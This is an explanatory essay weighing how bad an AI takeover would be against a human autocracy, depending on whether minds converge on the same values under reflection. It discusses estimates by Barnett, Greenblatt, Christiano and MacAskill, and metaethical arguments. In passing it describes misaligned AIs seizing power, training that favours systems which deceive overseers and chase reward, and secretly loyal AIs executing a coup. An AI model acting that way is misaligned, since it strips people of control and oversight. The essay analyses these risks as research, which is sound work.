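# How convergence of human and AI values under reflection shapes comparisons of AI takeover and human autocracy

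## What is being compared and what convergence means

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence worry about several ways most people could permanently lose their say over the future. One is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) seize effectively all power. Another is a human autocracy, in which one person or a small group holds effectively all power and has AI systems that obey them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists failure to control AI and authoritarian lock-in as separate sources of catastrophic risk.

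Almost nobody wants AI takeover or human autocracy, but one may be much worse than the other. The difference matters in practice because a measure against one can make the other more likely. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an example: a single AI developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, which might lower the risk of AI takeover, but it would also hold a great deal of power. Whether having a single developer would be better overall depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. That in turn depends on the old philosophical question of whether different minds that thought hard and well about what matters would end up valuing the same things.

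### The two outcomes

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. The definition excludes cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves, as well as a slower drift in which AI makes the world too complicated for anyone to understand or steer.

Suppose a company trains its AI systems mostly on engineering and research tasks with automatic scoring. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) lists some drives that such training might produce: making progress minute by minute, using resources well, and avoiding anything the task does not strictly require. Now suppose these systems come to run most laboratories, factories and weapons, and one day stop taking instructions. Humans may or may not survive. In either case, the AI systems would probably go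 on to build a growing civilisation of their own, as the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Calling AI takeover bad for the long run therefore means claiming that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control.

80,000 Hours describes the other outcome in a fictional story. In 2029 a company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035 executives at Apex and a second AI company could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. Their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter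 what the other members see, so every major decision goes the way the executives want.

The regime that follows could last a very long time. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes a hypothetical in which Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks it much more likely that the regime would design a population that sincerely endorses it, so no one would need to spy on anyone. Life under such a ruler could be comfortable. 80,000 Hours grants that AI might make nearly everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

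AI takeover and human autocracy differ in whether the AI systems obey a human. If AI systems secretly loyal to an executive carry out every step of a coup, the result is still a human autocracy.

### Value retained

Value retained is the fraction of the best achievable future's value that an outcome is expected to deliver. We write it as v_A for AI takeover and v_H for human autocracy.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines a future's value by comparing it with gambles. The best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, scores 1, and near-term extinction scores 0. Another future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two, and 0.1 if it is as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. Some futures would be worse than extinction, and these score below zero. Some moral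 views hold that certain pairs of outcomes cannot be compared, and the arithmetic below does not apply to those views.

Because v_H is an expected value, a v_H of 0.1 could describe a ruler who is sure to produce a future a tenth as good as the best one, or a ten per cent chance of a ruler who gets everything right and a ninety per cent chance of one who produces nothing of value. Davidson points out that the comparison is between the kind of human who would actually seize power and the kind of AI that would, and that both are probably worse than the average of their kind. Humans willing to take over the world are more likely to be ruthless or vain. An AI that takes over is one whose training failed somewhere, though Davidson thinks the failure may lie mostly in the training to cooperate and accept correction, and that the training towards good values could have partly worked.

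The comparison assumes throughout that only a narrow range of the futures humanity could reach would capture most of the achievable value. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call this assumption "no easy eutopia". It implies that a future could look wonderful to us and still capture almost none of that value.

Any such score also needs a standard, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or thinks. If they are right, v_A and v_H are matters of fact, and everyone alive could be mistaken about them. Moral anti-realists hold that there are no such truths, so the standard has to come from somebody's values, most naturally those the person making the judgement would hold after careful reflection. MacAskill thinks one can usually translate between the two ways of talking. Where a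 realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Even so, for an anti-realist, two people can give the same autocracy very different scores without either making a mistake, and the autocrat, scoring by his own values, may put his own rule near 1.

### Reflection and the three scenarios

Idealized reflection means thinking through one's values with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. It would resolve much present disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and full information would settle their dispute. The question of convergence is about any disagreement that would remain after such mistakes were corrected.

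Advanced AI might make something close to idealized reflection possible in practice. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of personal reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. The essay sets out three scenarios for where this reflection would lead under good conditions, such as the absence of an early lock-in that closes off the best futures before anyone has identified them.

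Under broad convergence, a fairly high share of humans, AIs and aliens would reach the same motivating values. Shared ancestry couldn't explain this, but it might happen because the arguments for one moral view are much stronger than the arguments for its rivals, or because having a good experience inclines whoever has it to believe that it is good. If broad convergence holds, it matters less than one might think whether an AI or a human dictator ends up in charge, because both would have a decent chance of reaching the same values.

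In human-only convergence, humans would generally come to agree with one another, but AIs and aliens would not join them. In this scenario, how good a ruler would be depends mostly on the ruler's species. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the converging group could also be smaller than humanity, such as "co-nationals" or "followers of the same religion". In that case, a human autocrat from outside the group might be little better than an AI.

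With no convergence, beings who start with different preferences would almost never reach the same values, however long they reflected. A human or AI ruler would steer towards a future that is excellent by the ruler's own values but close to worthless by almost everyone else's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse drew up this list to examine whether a person who cares about the far future should just try to gain as much personal power as possible. They weren't comparing AI takeover with autocracy, and they gave no values of v_A or v_H for the three cases. The scenarios still suit that comparison well because they are predictions about what values minds end up with, so even someone who finds the idea of moral truth confused can use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider human-only convergence less plausible than either of the other scenarios, though many people believe in it. The probabilities one gives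 to the three scenarios affect the final comparison a good deal.

### Why agreement in belief is not enough

Suppose that broad convergence is true and a dictator takes over the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts were fairly relaxed about this case. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. But the dictator could stop at any of these steps.

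An autocrat has to choose to reflect, and to do so in an open-ended way. Politicians today pick advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler with superintelligent advisers could do the same, and permit only reflection that leaves his religion or his nation's supremacy untouched. He would have less reason than most people to reflect more openly. Forethought's essay on path-dependence argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opposing arguments, and that a dictator could avoid ever hearing such arguments. 80,000 Hours sees some possibility that rulers who happened to care about getting things right would reflect more than the world would have done otherwise, though they would draw on a narrow set of experiences.

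A ruler who reflects also has to be motivated by the conclusions he reaches, which is why the scenarios refer to motivating values and not just beliefs. (Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely judging an act right automatically brings some motivation to do it.) MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of a birthday present. You may strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical thought you would no longer see any justification for favouring your partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people buy the present anyway. If a wiser version of themselves wanted strange things, they would be more likely to find that version alien than to obey it. A ruler could react the same way on a much larger scale, and so could an AI system that had taken over, if it cared about its current goals and not about what it would care about after reflection.

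So a favourable convergence scenario makes a high v_H or v_A possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both figures also depend on the chance that whoever rules will reflect and then act on the result.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Given values for v_H and v_A, there are at least three reasonable ways to say how far apart they are.

The loss ratio is the value lost to AI takeover divided by the value lost to human autocracy, (1 − v_A)/(1 − v_H). The retention ratio is the value retained under human autocracy divided by the value retained under AI takeover, v_H/v_A. The value gap is the difference, v_H − v_A, which measures how much value depends on which of the two happens.

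The numbers in the following table illustrate how the measures behave and are not anyone's estimates. For example, the v_H of 0.5 in the human-only row can represent an even chance that the autocrat reflects and acts on the result, with almost nothing of value if he does not.

| Scenario | v_H | v_A | Loss ratio | Retention ratio | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convergence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
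| Human-only convergence | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 50 | 0.49 |
| No convergence | 0.001 | 0.0001 | about 1.001 | 10 | 0.0009 |

AI takeover and human autocracy can lose similar amounts of value whether both outcomes are good or both are dreadful. The loss ratio is fairly close to 1 under both broad convergence and no convergence. But under broad convergence each outcome keeps at least half the value of the best future, while under no convergence each loses at least 99.9 per cent of it.

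Claims that human rule would be better "by a wide margin" have a similar problem, because the size of the margin depends on whether one compares the value retained or the value lost. With no convergence, the autocrat retains ten times as much value as the AI, but their losses differ by less than a tenth of one per cent. With human-only convergence, the autocrat retains 50 times as much value as the AI, while the AI loses just under twice as much as the autocrat.

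If AI takeover is no worse than extinction, v_A is at least 0 and the loss ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − v_H). When v_H is 0.5, for example, the loss ratio is at most 2, even if the AI's civilisation is worthless. Anyone who says that AI takeover would lose ten times as much value as autocracy must therefore think that autocracy would retain at least 90 per cent of the value of the best achievable future, which is very optimistic. The retention ratio has no upper limit and is very sensitive to v_A, the quantity that is hardest to estimate. In the human-only row, cutting v_A from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the retention ratio from 50 to 500, but the loss ratio only from 1.98 to about 2.

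The value gap is the most useful of the three for choosing between policies that make one outcome more likely at the expense of the other. Moving one percentage point of probability from AI takeover to human autocracy gains 0.49 per cent of the best future's value in the human-only row, 0.1 per cent in the broad row, and 0.0009 per cent in the row without convergence. The gain under human-only convergence is more than five hundred times the gain under no convergence, a difference one would not expect from either ratio.

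The value gap also remains meaningful when an outcome is worse than extinction, but the retention ratio does not. Forethought's essay on path-dependence treats such an outcome as a real possibility for autocracy in particular, because the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadists, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Suppose this risk lowers v_H to −0.1 while v_A stays at 0.01. The value gap is then −0.11 and the loss ratio is 0.9, and both correctly indicate that the autocracy is worse. The retention ratio is −10, which has no meaningful interpretation.

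## Published estimates and the convergence they assume

In December 2023, Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much value an AI takeover would retain. They were arguing in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited resources. *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023) had asked for the best article arguing that AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, because Barnett disagreed with much of that case and wanted something to reply to. (A different Barnett co-wrote the research agenda on avoiding extinction.) One of his disagreements was about how bad it would be, from a utilitarian point of view, for humans to lose power. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought it would be quite bad.

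### Aliens, AIs and human control

Greenblatt told Barnett on 23 December that he would be reasonably happy to turn the universe over to aliens, and gave 50–90 per cent as an example of how much value they might achieve relative to human control. He felt much the same about dogs, if someone made them as intelligent as humans by a reasonable process. For AIs that had taken over, his example was 10–30 per cent. These percentages are relative to what humans would achieve if they stayed in control, not to the best achievable future.

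Greenblatt scored aliens higher than AI systems that learned from human writing, a view Barnett called bizarre. Greenblatt relied partly on a principle of fair exchange, that because aliens are in roughly our position, we should be fairly content to swap places with them. He also put less weight on his values that seemed to depend on accidents of human evolution, so it mattered less to him if aliens lacked them. He thought these intuitions applied less well to AI. His main worry about the aliens was that they might be sadistic or have no empathy.

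The low figure for AIs has more to do with how they would have come to power. Greenblatt used "takeover" to mean an AI coup or revolution, and like Davidson he took a successful one as a sign that training had failed. He described AI systems that spend the equivalent of 100 million years predicting the next word of low-quality web text and machine-generated data, compared with 3 million years or less for the training runs of 2023. Their developers then select aggressively for results, which favours systems that trick their overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly. Greenblatt said this was somewhat worse than he expected, and that he could imagine learning facts about AI systems that would make him feel much better about a takeover.

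Barnett replied that AI systems learn from our data and that people will presumably work hard to align them, whereas nothing as robust would bring aliens' values close to ours. He thought preferring aliens to AI was a bit like preferring them to our own genetically engineered descendants. He didn't accept that a successful takeover would be strong evidence of failed training. He also argued that AI isn't alone in facing pressure to deceive, because evolution and culture also produce creatures that lie about their motives. He suspected that what people say they would do as world dictator often differs from what they would really do. He used the dictator only as an analogy, and neither man said how much value a real one would retain.

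Greenblatt then asked for numbers. On 24 December Barnett gave four, setting the value, from his own perspective, of aligned AI built the next day at 100 per cent. The last row below is a simple division, not a figure he gave.

| | Built now | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |
| Unaligned as a share of aligned | 15% | 50% |

On these figures, waiting a century halves the value even if the AI is aligned. Barnett explained that he values humanity as a species less than he values the people who exist now, their relationships and communities, their present values, and the existence of thinking, feeling beings with good lives. He wrote that much of this will be gone in 100 years. This explains the fall from 100 to 50 but not the rise from 15 to 25.

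After a long argument, Barnett had named a figure inside Greenblatt's range. A couple of hours earlier, Greenblatt had written that perhaps they had only minor quantitative disagreements. But the two figures measure different things. Greenblatt's is conditional on a coup, while Barnett's covers unaligned AI in general. Barnett thought "takeover" was so ambiguous that it could mean something almost inevitable and not inherently bad, or something bad but not very likely. The two also judge outcomes by different standards. Greenblatt cares mainly about how the resources of the far future get used, and by that standard the loss of today's communities would matter very little.

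Neither man spelled out what he assumed about convergence, and Greenblatt's figures don't fit any of the three scenarios well. Under human-only convergence, aliens should do about as badly as AIs. Under broad convergence, AIs should do better than 10–30 per cent, unless they usually fail to reflect or to act on the result. Perhaps Greenblatt expects the values of evolved creatures to converge to some extent, but not those of ruthlessly selected AI systems. But under the principle about swapping places, aliens get some credit even if their values never converge with ours, so we can't read 50–90 per cent as his probability that they would. Barnett's case rests on the values AI systems start with. He expects them to inherit some of ours from our data, which could happen even if reflection never made the values of different minds converge.

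Greenblatt has since published estimates of how deadly an AI takeover would be, but these are not estimates of the future's value. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, in expectation, and would have around a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction. But keeping everyone alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, mostly by slightly delaying their industrial expansion. An AI that cared about us very slightly could therefore spare everyone and still do nothing of value with the rest of the universe. Greenblatt's only comment on value in the *Notes* is that the future would likely be "much less good".

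### An essay that both sides cite

Greenblatt and Barnett each thought he had the support of the same essay, Paul Christiano's *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do.

Christiano sees two ways in which it could be good for AI systems built by humans to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. The AIs might be aligned, so that achieving their goals also achieves ours. Or they might want something else, and we might still have reason to be glad that they flourish on their own terms. He spends most of his time on alignment and regards the second possibility as a plausible plan B. If forced to guess, he says, he would expect plan B to recover 25 per cent of the value we lose by building unaligned AI, but more thinking could change that figure to zero or to more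 than 90 per cent.

If unaligned AI would otherwise be worth nothing, this implies that it retains a quarter of the value of aligned AI. Christiano requires far more of a "good successor", an AI to which we could reasonably hand the universe. He would have to prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as aligned AI. He asks which unaligned AIs, if any, would reach that level.

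One of Christiano's candidates is deliberately far-fetched. We simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than our own, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would be much like Greenblatt's aliens. Christiano finds the golden rule argument for doing this very compelling: if we were the ones in the simulation, we would want our creators to do the same for us. That argument applies whether or not the simulated people would ever come to agree with us about what is valuable, so a high score for them, like the high score for aliens, is little evidence of convergence.

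In the passage Greenblatt quoted to Barnett, Christiano warns against being happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks this attitude comes from picturing AI systems as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to picture them as the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing some weird analogue of maximising profit. He adds that neither analogy is remotely accurate and that the question is really complicated. Greenblatt took the passage as a good argument that AIs created in the default way might have low moral value. Barnett, who had just reread the essay, took its main argument to be that unaligned AI might be valuable even if we would prefer aligned AI. Barnett thought he had been arguing the same thing.

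Both readings of Christiano are fair, since he rejects the assumption that unaligned AI would be fine and also the assumption that it would be worthless. Greenblatt and Barnett each cited him against the view he thought the other held. Once they compared positions, Greenblatt said that 10–30 per cent was a lot of value, and Barnett agreed that we shouldn't be happy with AIs doing whatever they choose.

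Barnett returned to the subject in 2024 with *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which also quotes Christiano's warning. He guesses, based on a poll he ran on Twitter, that people who expect very little value from unaligned AI either have a stereotype in mind, usually the paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible), or assume that an unaligned AI's preferences would be alien or random. Such a poll can help explain why people give low estimates, but it can't show whether those estimates are wrong.

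### MacAskill's changes of mind

All of these figures take human control or aligned AI as the reference point, without estimating how good that would be. MacAskill's estimates bear on this. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought the expected value of the future, given survival, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after meeting some of the arguments that later went into Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly to 5–10 per cent after analysing them in more depth.

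He raised his estimate because people in the future might aim for the best outcomes. A figure below 1 per cent is natural if only a narrow range of futures is any good and nothing steers us towards it, but the narrowness is less of an obstacle if people are trying to reach that range. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

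MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under good conditions, that most people with power would converge on the right moral view and want to act on it. They see more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who reach that view and bargain with everyone else. That would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but a single ruler who was no more likely than anyone else to belong to the minority would have only a one-in-a-million chance. Forethought's essay lists concentration of power among the things that could block this route to a good future. The 5–10 per cent is an average over the ways a surviving civilisation might go, and we would expect autocracies to fall below it if good futures depend mainly on bargaining.

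A worked example in Forethought's essay suggests how strongly such estimates depend on convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power. They suppose that with no convergence, the future is on track to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person held all the power. With broad convergence and survival, they suppose it achieves 10 per cent of its potential value. They chose these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, but the second is about ten million times the first. Anyone who accepts numbers even roughly like these, and whose overall estimate is 5 or 10 per cent, must be getting almost all of it from futures with at least some convergence.

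### From human control to autocracy

When Greenblatt compared AI with human control in Barnett's thread, he said he felt notably better about the decision-making of current power structures in the West and in AI labs than about the motivations that training would probably give to AIs. He also wanted humans to stay in control, have AI systems do a huge amount of research or philosophy, and only then decide what should happen. The human control he described involves many decision-makers and a long period of thought. An autocracy guarantees neither, so we can't apply his numbers directly to a comparison between AI takeover and autocracy.

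The conversion needs three quantities. Let c be the value retained under human control, as a fraction of the best achievable future. Let a be the fraction of c that AI takeover retains, and h the fraction of c that autocracy retains. Then v_A = ca and v_H = ch, and the three measures become:

- loss ratio = (1 − ca)/(1 − ch)
- retention ratio = h/a
- value gap = c(h − a)

Greenblatt's 10–30 per cent is a guess at the value of a. The table uses a = 0.2, the middle of his range, with several values of h. The values of h and the two values of c are illustrative. Human control is as good as the best achievable future if c = 1, and about as good as the top of MacAskill's range if c = 0.1.

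| Autocracy's share of the value of human control (h) | Loss ratio, c = 1 | Loss ratio, c = 0.1 | Value gap, c = 1 | Value gap, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.08 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

If AI takeover retains 20 per cent of the value of human control and autocracy retains 50 per cent, AI takeover loses 1.6 times as much value as autocracy. If autocracy also retains 20 per cent, the two outcomes are equally bad. Both results measure losses relative to human control. If we instead measure losses from a best achievable future ten times as good as human control, the 1.6 falls to 1.03, because human control already falls 90 per cent short of that future. Using 1.6 to compare losses from the best achievable future therefore assumes that human control would achieve it. In the first example, autocracy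 retains 2.5 times as much value as AI takeover on either baseline, because the value of human control cancels out of that ratio.

Greenblatt's range also allows either outcome to be worse. With c = 1 and h = 0.5, raising a from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the loss ratio from 1.8 to 1.4. With h = 0.2, the ratio falls from 1.13 to 0.88, so AI takeover is worse at the low end of the range and autocracy is worse at the high end. Davidson argues that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, which can be read as saying that h may well be lower than a.

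The comparison therefore depends on h, which none of the estimates above provides. Human convergence also matters more for h than for any other quantity. If humans converge under reflection, h could be close to 1 for an autocrat who reflects and acts on the result. If they don't, h depends on how much the autocrat's values happen to overlap with everyone else's, and on whether he leaves other people any resources to use as they see fit.

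Some people think it doesn't much matter whether humans or AI end up in charge, because "either way we've lost most of the value of the future". Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, includes this view in a list of complaints about the distinction between human and AI takeover in *New 80k problem profile*, without endorsing it or giving numbers. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. An autocracy that keeps 45 per cent of the value and an AI takeover that keeps 1 per cent have both lost most of it, but the autocracy keeps far more. The conclusion follows only if both outcomes lose nearly everything, or if both lose about the same amount.

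Hadshar also touches on the disagreement about h, which depends on whether a dictator would reflect and then pursue the good. Hadshar calls the arguments on both sides "galaxy-brained" and, for now, finds common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor more compelling, while admitting that this is woolly. One commenter on *New 80k problem profile* rates the risk from power concentration as equal to or greater than the risk from AI takeover, but doesn't separate how likely each outcome is from how bad it would be, so the rating doesn't supply the missing comparison.

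### How much the guesses can tell us

Greenblatt told Barnett that he had spent "maybe 1 person day" on how much worse AI takeover is than human control. He guessed that the people he would be interested in deferring to had together done less than three years of full-time work on the question, which he found remarkable given its importance for the long-run future. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about his exact numbers either. Christiano's range runs from zero to above 90 per cent, and MacAskill's estimate rose roughly tenfold when he encountered new arguments. These estimates rest on so little work that we shouldn't read anything into the difference between 15 and 25 per cent.

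The estimates from Christiano (25 per cent), Greenblatt (10–30) and Barnett (15) are probably closer together than they would have been if the three men had worked separately. Greenblatt and Barnett had both read Christiano's essay before they gave their numbers, and Greenblatt said that he almost entirely agreed with it.

The numbers are also easy to mix up because 25 per cent has four different meanings in this small literature. It is Christiano's guess at the value recovered when unaligned AI flourishes, Barnett's score for unaligned AI built in a century, Greenblatt's probability of an AI takeover, and his probability of human extinction if a takeover happens. Only the first two are about value, and they have different denominators.

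Still, writing the numbers down did some good. Barnett had been arguing for days that other people cared too much about the human species as such, and he felt he consistently had trouble getting this across. Then he wrote that aligned AI built in 100 years would be worth 50 per cent, and within an hour a commenter called frib asked what could explain such a huge drop. The answer, that Barnett cares most about the people and communities that exist now, explained his disagreement with Greenblatt better than the percentage did.

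## Whether an AI or an autocrat would act on moral truth

These estimates mostly leave open how a ruler who starts with bad values could end up with good ones. If there are moral truths, as moral realism holds, perhaps any clever enough mind would work them out, much as it would work out that there are infinitely many primes, and then act on them. In that case, it would hardly matter whether an AI or an autocrat had taken over.

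The argument for this parity has four steps:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks.
2. A capable mind that reflects for long enough will discover them.
3. Discovering them will give that mind some motivation to act on them.
4. The motivation will be strong enough to decide what the mind does.

According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström argued in 2018 that a superintelligent AI would have to be moral if moral truths exist, minds can know them, and knowing them motivates action. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims more confidently that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". If a genuine moral agent is one that acts on moral reasons, this claim is trivially true, and we still don't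 know whether an AI that seized power would be one.

Step 1, which most specialists accept or lean towards, holds for both rulers or for neither. The other steps could easily turn out differently for an AI and a human.

### Finding the truth

An AI seems well placed to take step 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This seems to suggest that intelligence helps with morality in humans. But opposing Nazism takes some concern for its victims as well as the ability to see that it is wrong, so we can't infer how much intelligence would help a mind that lacked that concern.

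Street's (2006) *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* also gives a reason to doubt that humans can discover mind-independent moral truths at all. It starts from the premise that natural selection influenced what we value. Creatures that ran towards their predators or attacked their own young left few descendants, so we value survival and think our children have a special claim on us. Selection acted on basic tendencies like these, and our considered judgements grew out of them. If we had evolved like lions, males might often feel called on to kill another male's offspring, and females might not blame them for it.

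A realist has to explain how the evolutionary pressures on our moral beliefs relate to the moral truths. If there is no relation, evolution would have led us to true moral beliefs only by luck. The realist could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Believing that you should help those who help you is useful because it gets you to help them, whether or not the belief is true, just as a reflex is useful because it pulls your hand away from a hot surface.

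Street argues that we can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements (together with the non-moral facts). If evolution has contaminated all our moral judgements, even another million years of idealized reflection would not solve the problem, because it would rely on the same contaminated judgements. Street concludes that realism is false, in which case the parity argument fails at step 1. A realist who accepts the rest of her reasoning has to conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong, which casts doubt on step 2.

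Realists have replied in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes another common response. If Street's argument refuted realism about reasons for action, it would also refute realism about reasons for belief, and it is hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This response may show that Street's argument contains a mistake, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to know a moral truth.

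Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, explains how evolution could have given us mostly true moral beliefs. Evolution made us enjoy food, sex, social standing and the welfare of our children, and we came to value these things because we enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, and pain usually bad, then the beliefs we formed this way are mostly true. Our ancestors wouldn't have needed to perceive any moral facts, because evolution would have made an activity good by making it pleasant. If pleasure is not usually good, Skarsaune adds, then most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, and realists should admit it.

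This seems the most promising reply, but it supports only a small part of morality. Skarsaune sets aside the stronger claim that anyone's pleasure gives everyone a reason to promote it. A dictator could therefore learn that his own pleasure is good for him without learning what to do with the other galaxies.

Training on human text probably passes Street's problem on to AI, at least in part. A model that learns morality from our writing begins its reflection with our judgements, so any systematic error that evolution put into them could carry over, however fast the model thinks. Its agreement with us would also be weak evidence that we are right, because the same influences would have shaped both sets of judgements. Agreement from a mind that had learned its values from some other source would be much better evidence. Later training adds a pressure that looks much like the one Street attributes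 to natural selection, since it rewards outputs that score well whether or not the moral judgements behind them are true.

Skarsaune's reply applies only partly to AI. An AI could inherit our more reliable beliefs about what is good for humans. If it also took pleasure in whatever training rewarded, those things would be good for it in the way that food is good for us, but this link between what it pursued and what has value would be missing if it felt nothing.

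### Knowing what is right and not caring

A professor of moral philosophy might reliably know which acts are wrong, publish excellent papers and give sound advice, yet feel no inclination to avoid wrong acts herself. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Externalists think she is possible because, in their view, a moral judgement moves people only when combined with some desire, such as a desire to be moral, and she lacks one. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it. They say the professor doesn't really judge anything wrong, and uses the word only to mean what other people call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares this use of the word to that of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong".

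There may be real amoralists. The philosopher Adina Roskies points to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies argues that these patients refute internalism. Her critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts or have some motivation.

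Many internalists now defend the weaker claim that moral judgement motivates people who are rational or psychologically normal. This claim avoids some of the counterexamples, but it is less useful for the parity argument. A man ruthless enough to seize the world may not be psychologically normal, and it is unclear what "psychologically normal" would mean for an AI.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief can motivate anyone without a desire. Followers of David Hume say that it can't. On their view, beliefs represent how the world is and desires move people to change it, so a person who believes she has a duty to give to famine relief will donate only if she also wants something that the donation would achieve. Philosophers closer to Immanuel Kant think that reason can motivate us without any prior desire. If a person believes in the duty but doesn't give, they explain this by competing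 motives or by other differences between her beliefs and those of someone who does.

Some of these views conflict. If moral judgements always motivate, and beliefs never motivate on their own, then moral judgements are not beliefs. But realists think they are beliefs, and that some are true. So someone who accepts both realism and unqualified internalism will usually have to reject the Humean theory. The table shows the main combinations.

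| Internalism | Humean theory | Compatible with realism? | A ruler who discovered the moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True without exception | True | Usually thought not | There would be no such truth to discover |
| True without exception | False | Yes | Would feel some motivation, from the belief itself |
| True of rational agents | True | Yes, according to the philosopher Michael Smith | Would feel some motivation, if rational |
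| False | True | Yes | Would need a suitable desire |
| False | False | Yes | Might be moved by the belief alone, or might not |

None of these combinations establishes step 4, because some motivation to do what is right may be much too weak to make someone do it. A dictator could sincerely believe that he should give up power, feel a real pull towards doing so, and still keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation. Plato accepted it, at least as J. L. Mackie read him. The philosopher-kings of the *Republic* could have unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good would overrule any contrary inclination. If Plato were right, there would be a good case for autocracy, provided the autocrat had the right education.

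Even the strongest internalism doesn't help much with step 3. Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral knowledge would cause a mind to do. A strong internalist can accept that a superintelligent AI might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. She would only add that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, is "not comforting".

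### Why an AI might keep its goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also counts against step 3. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

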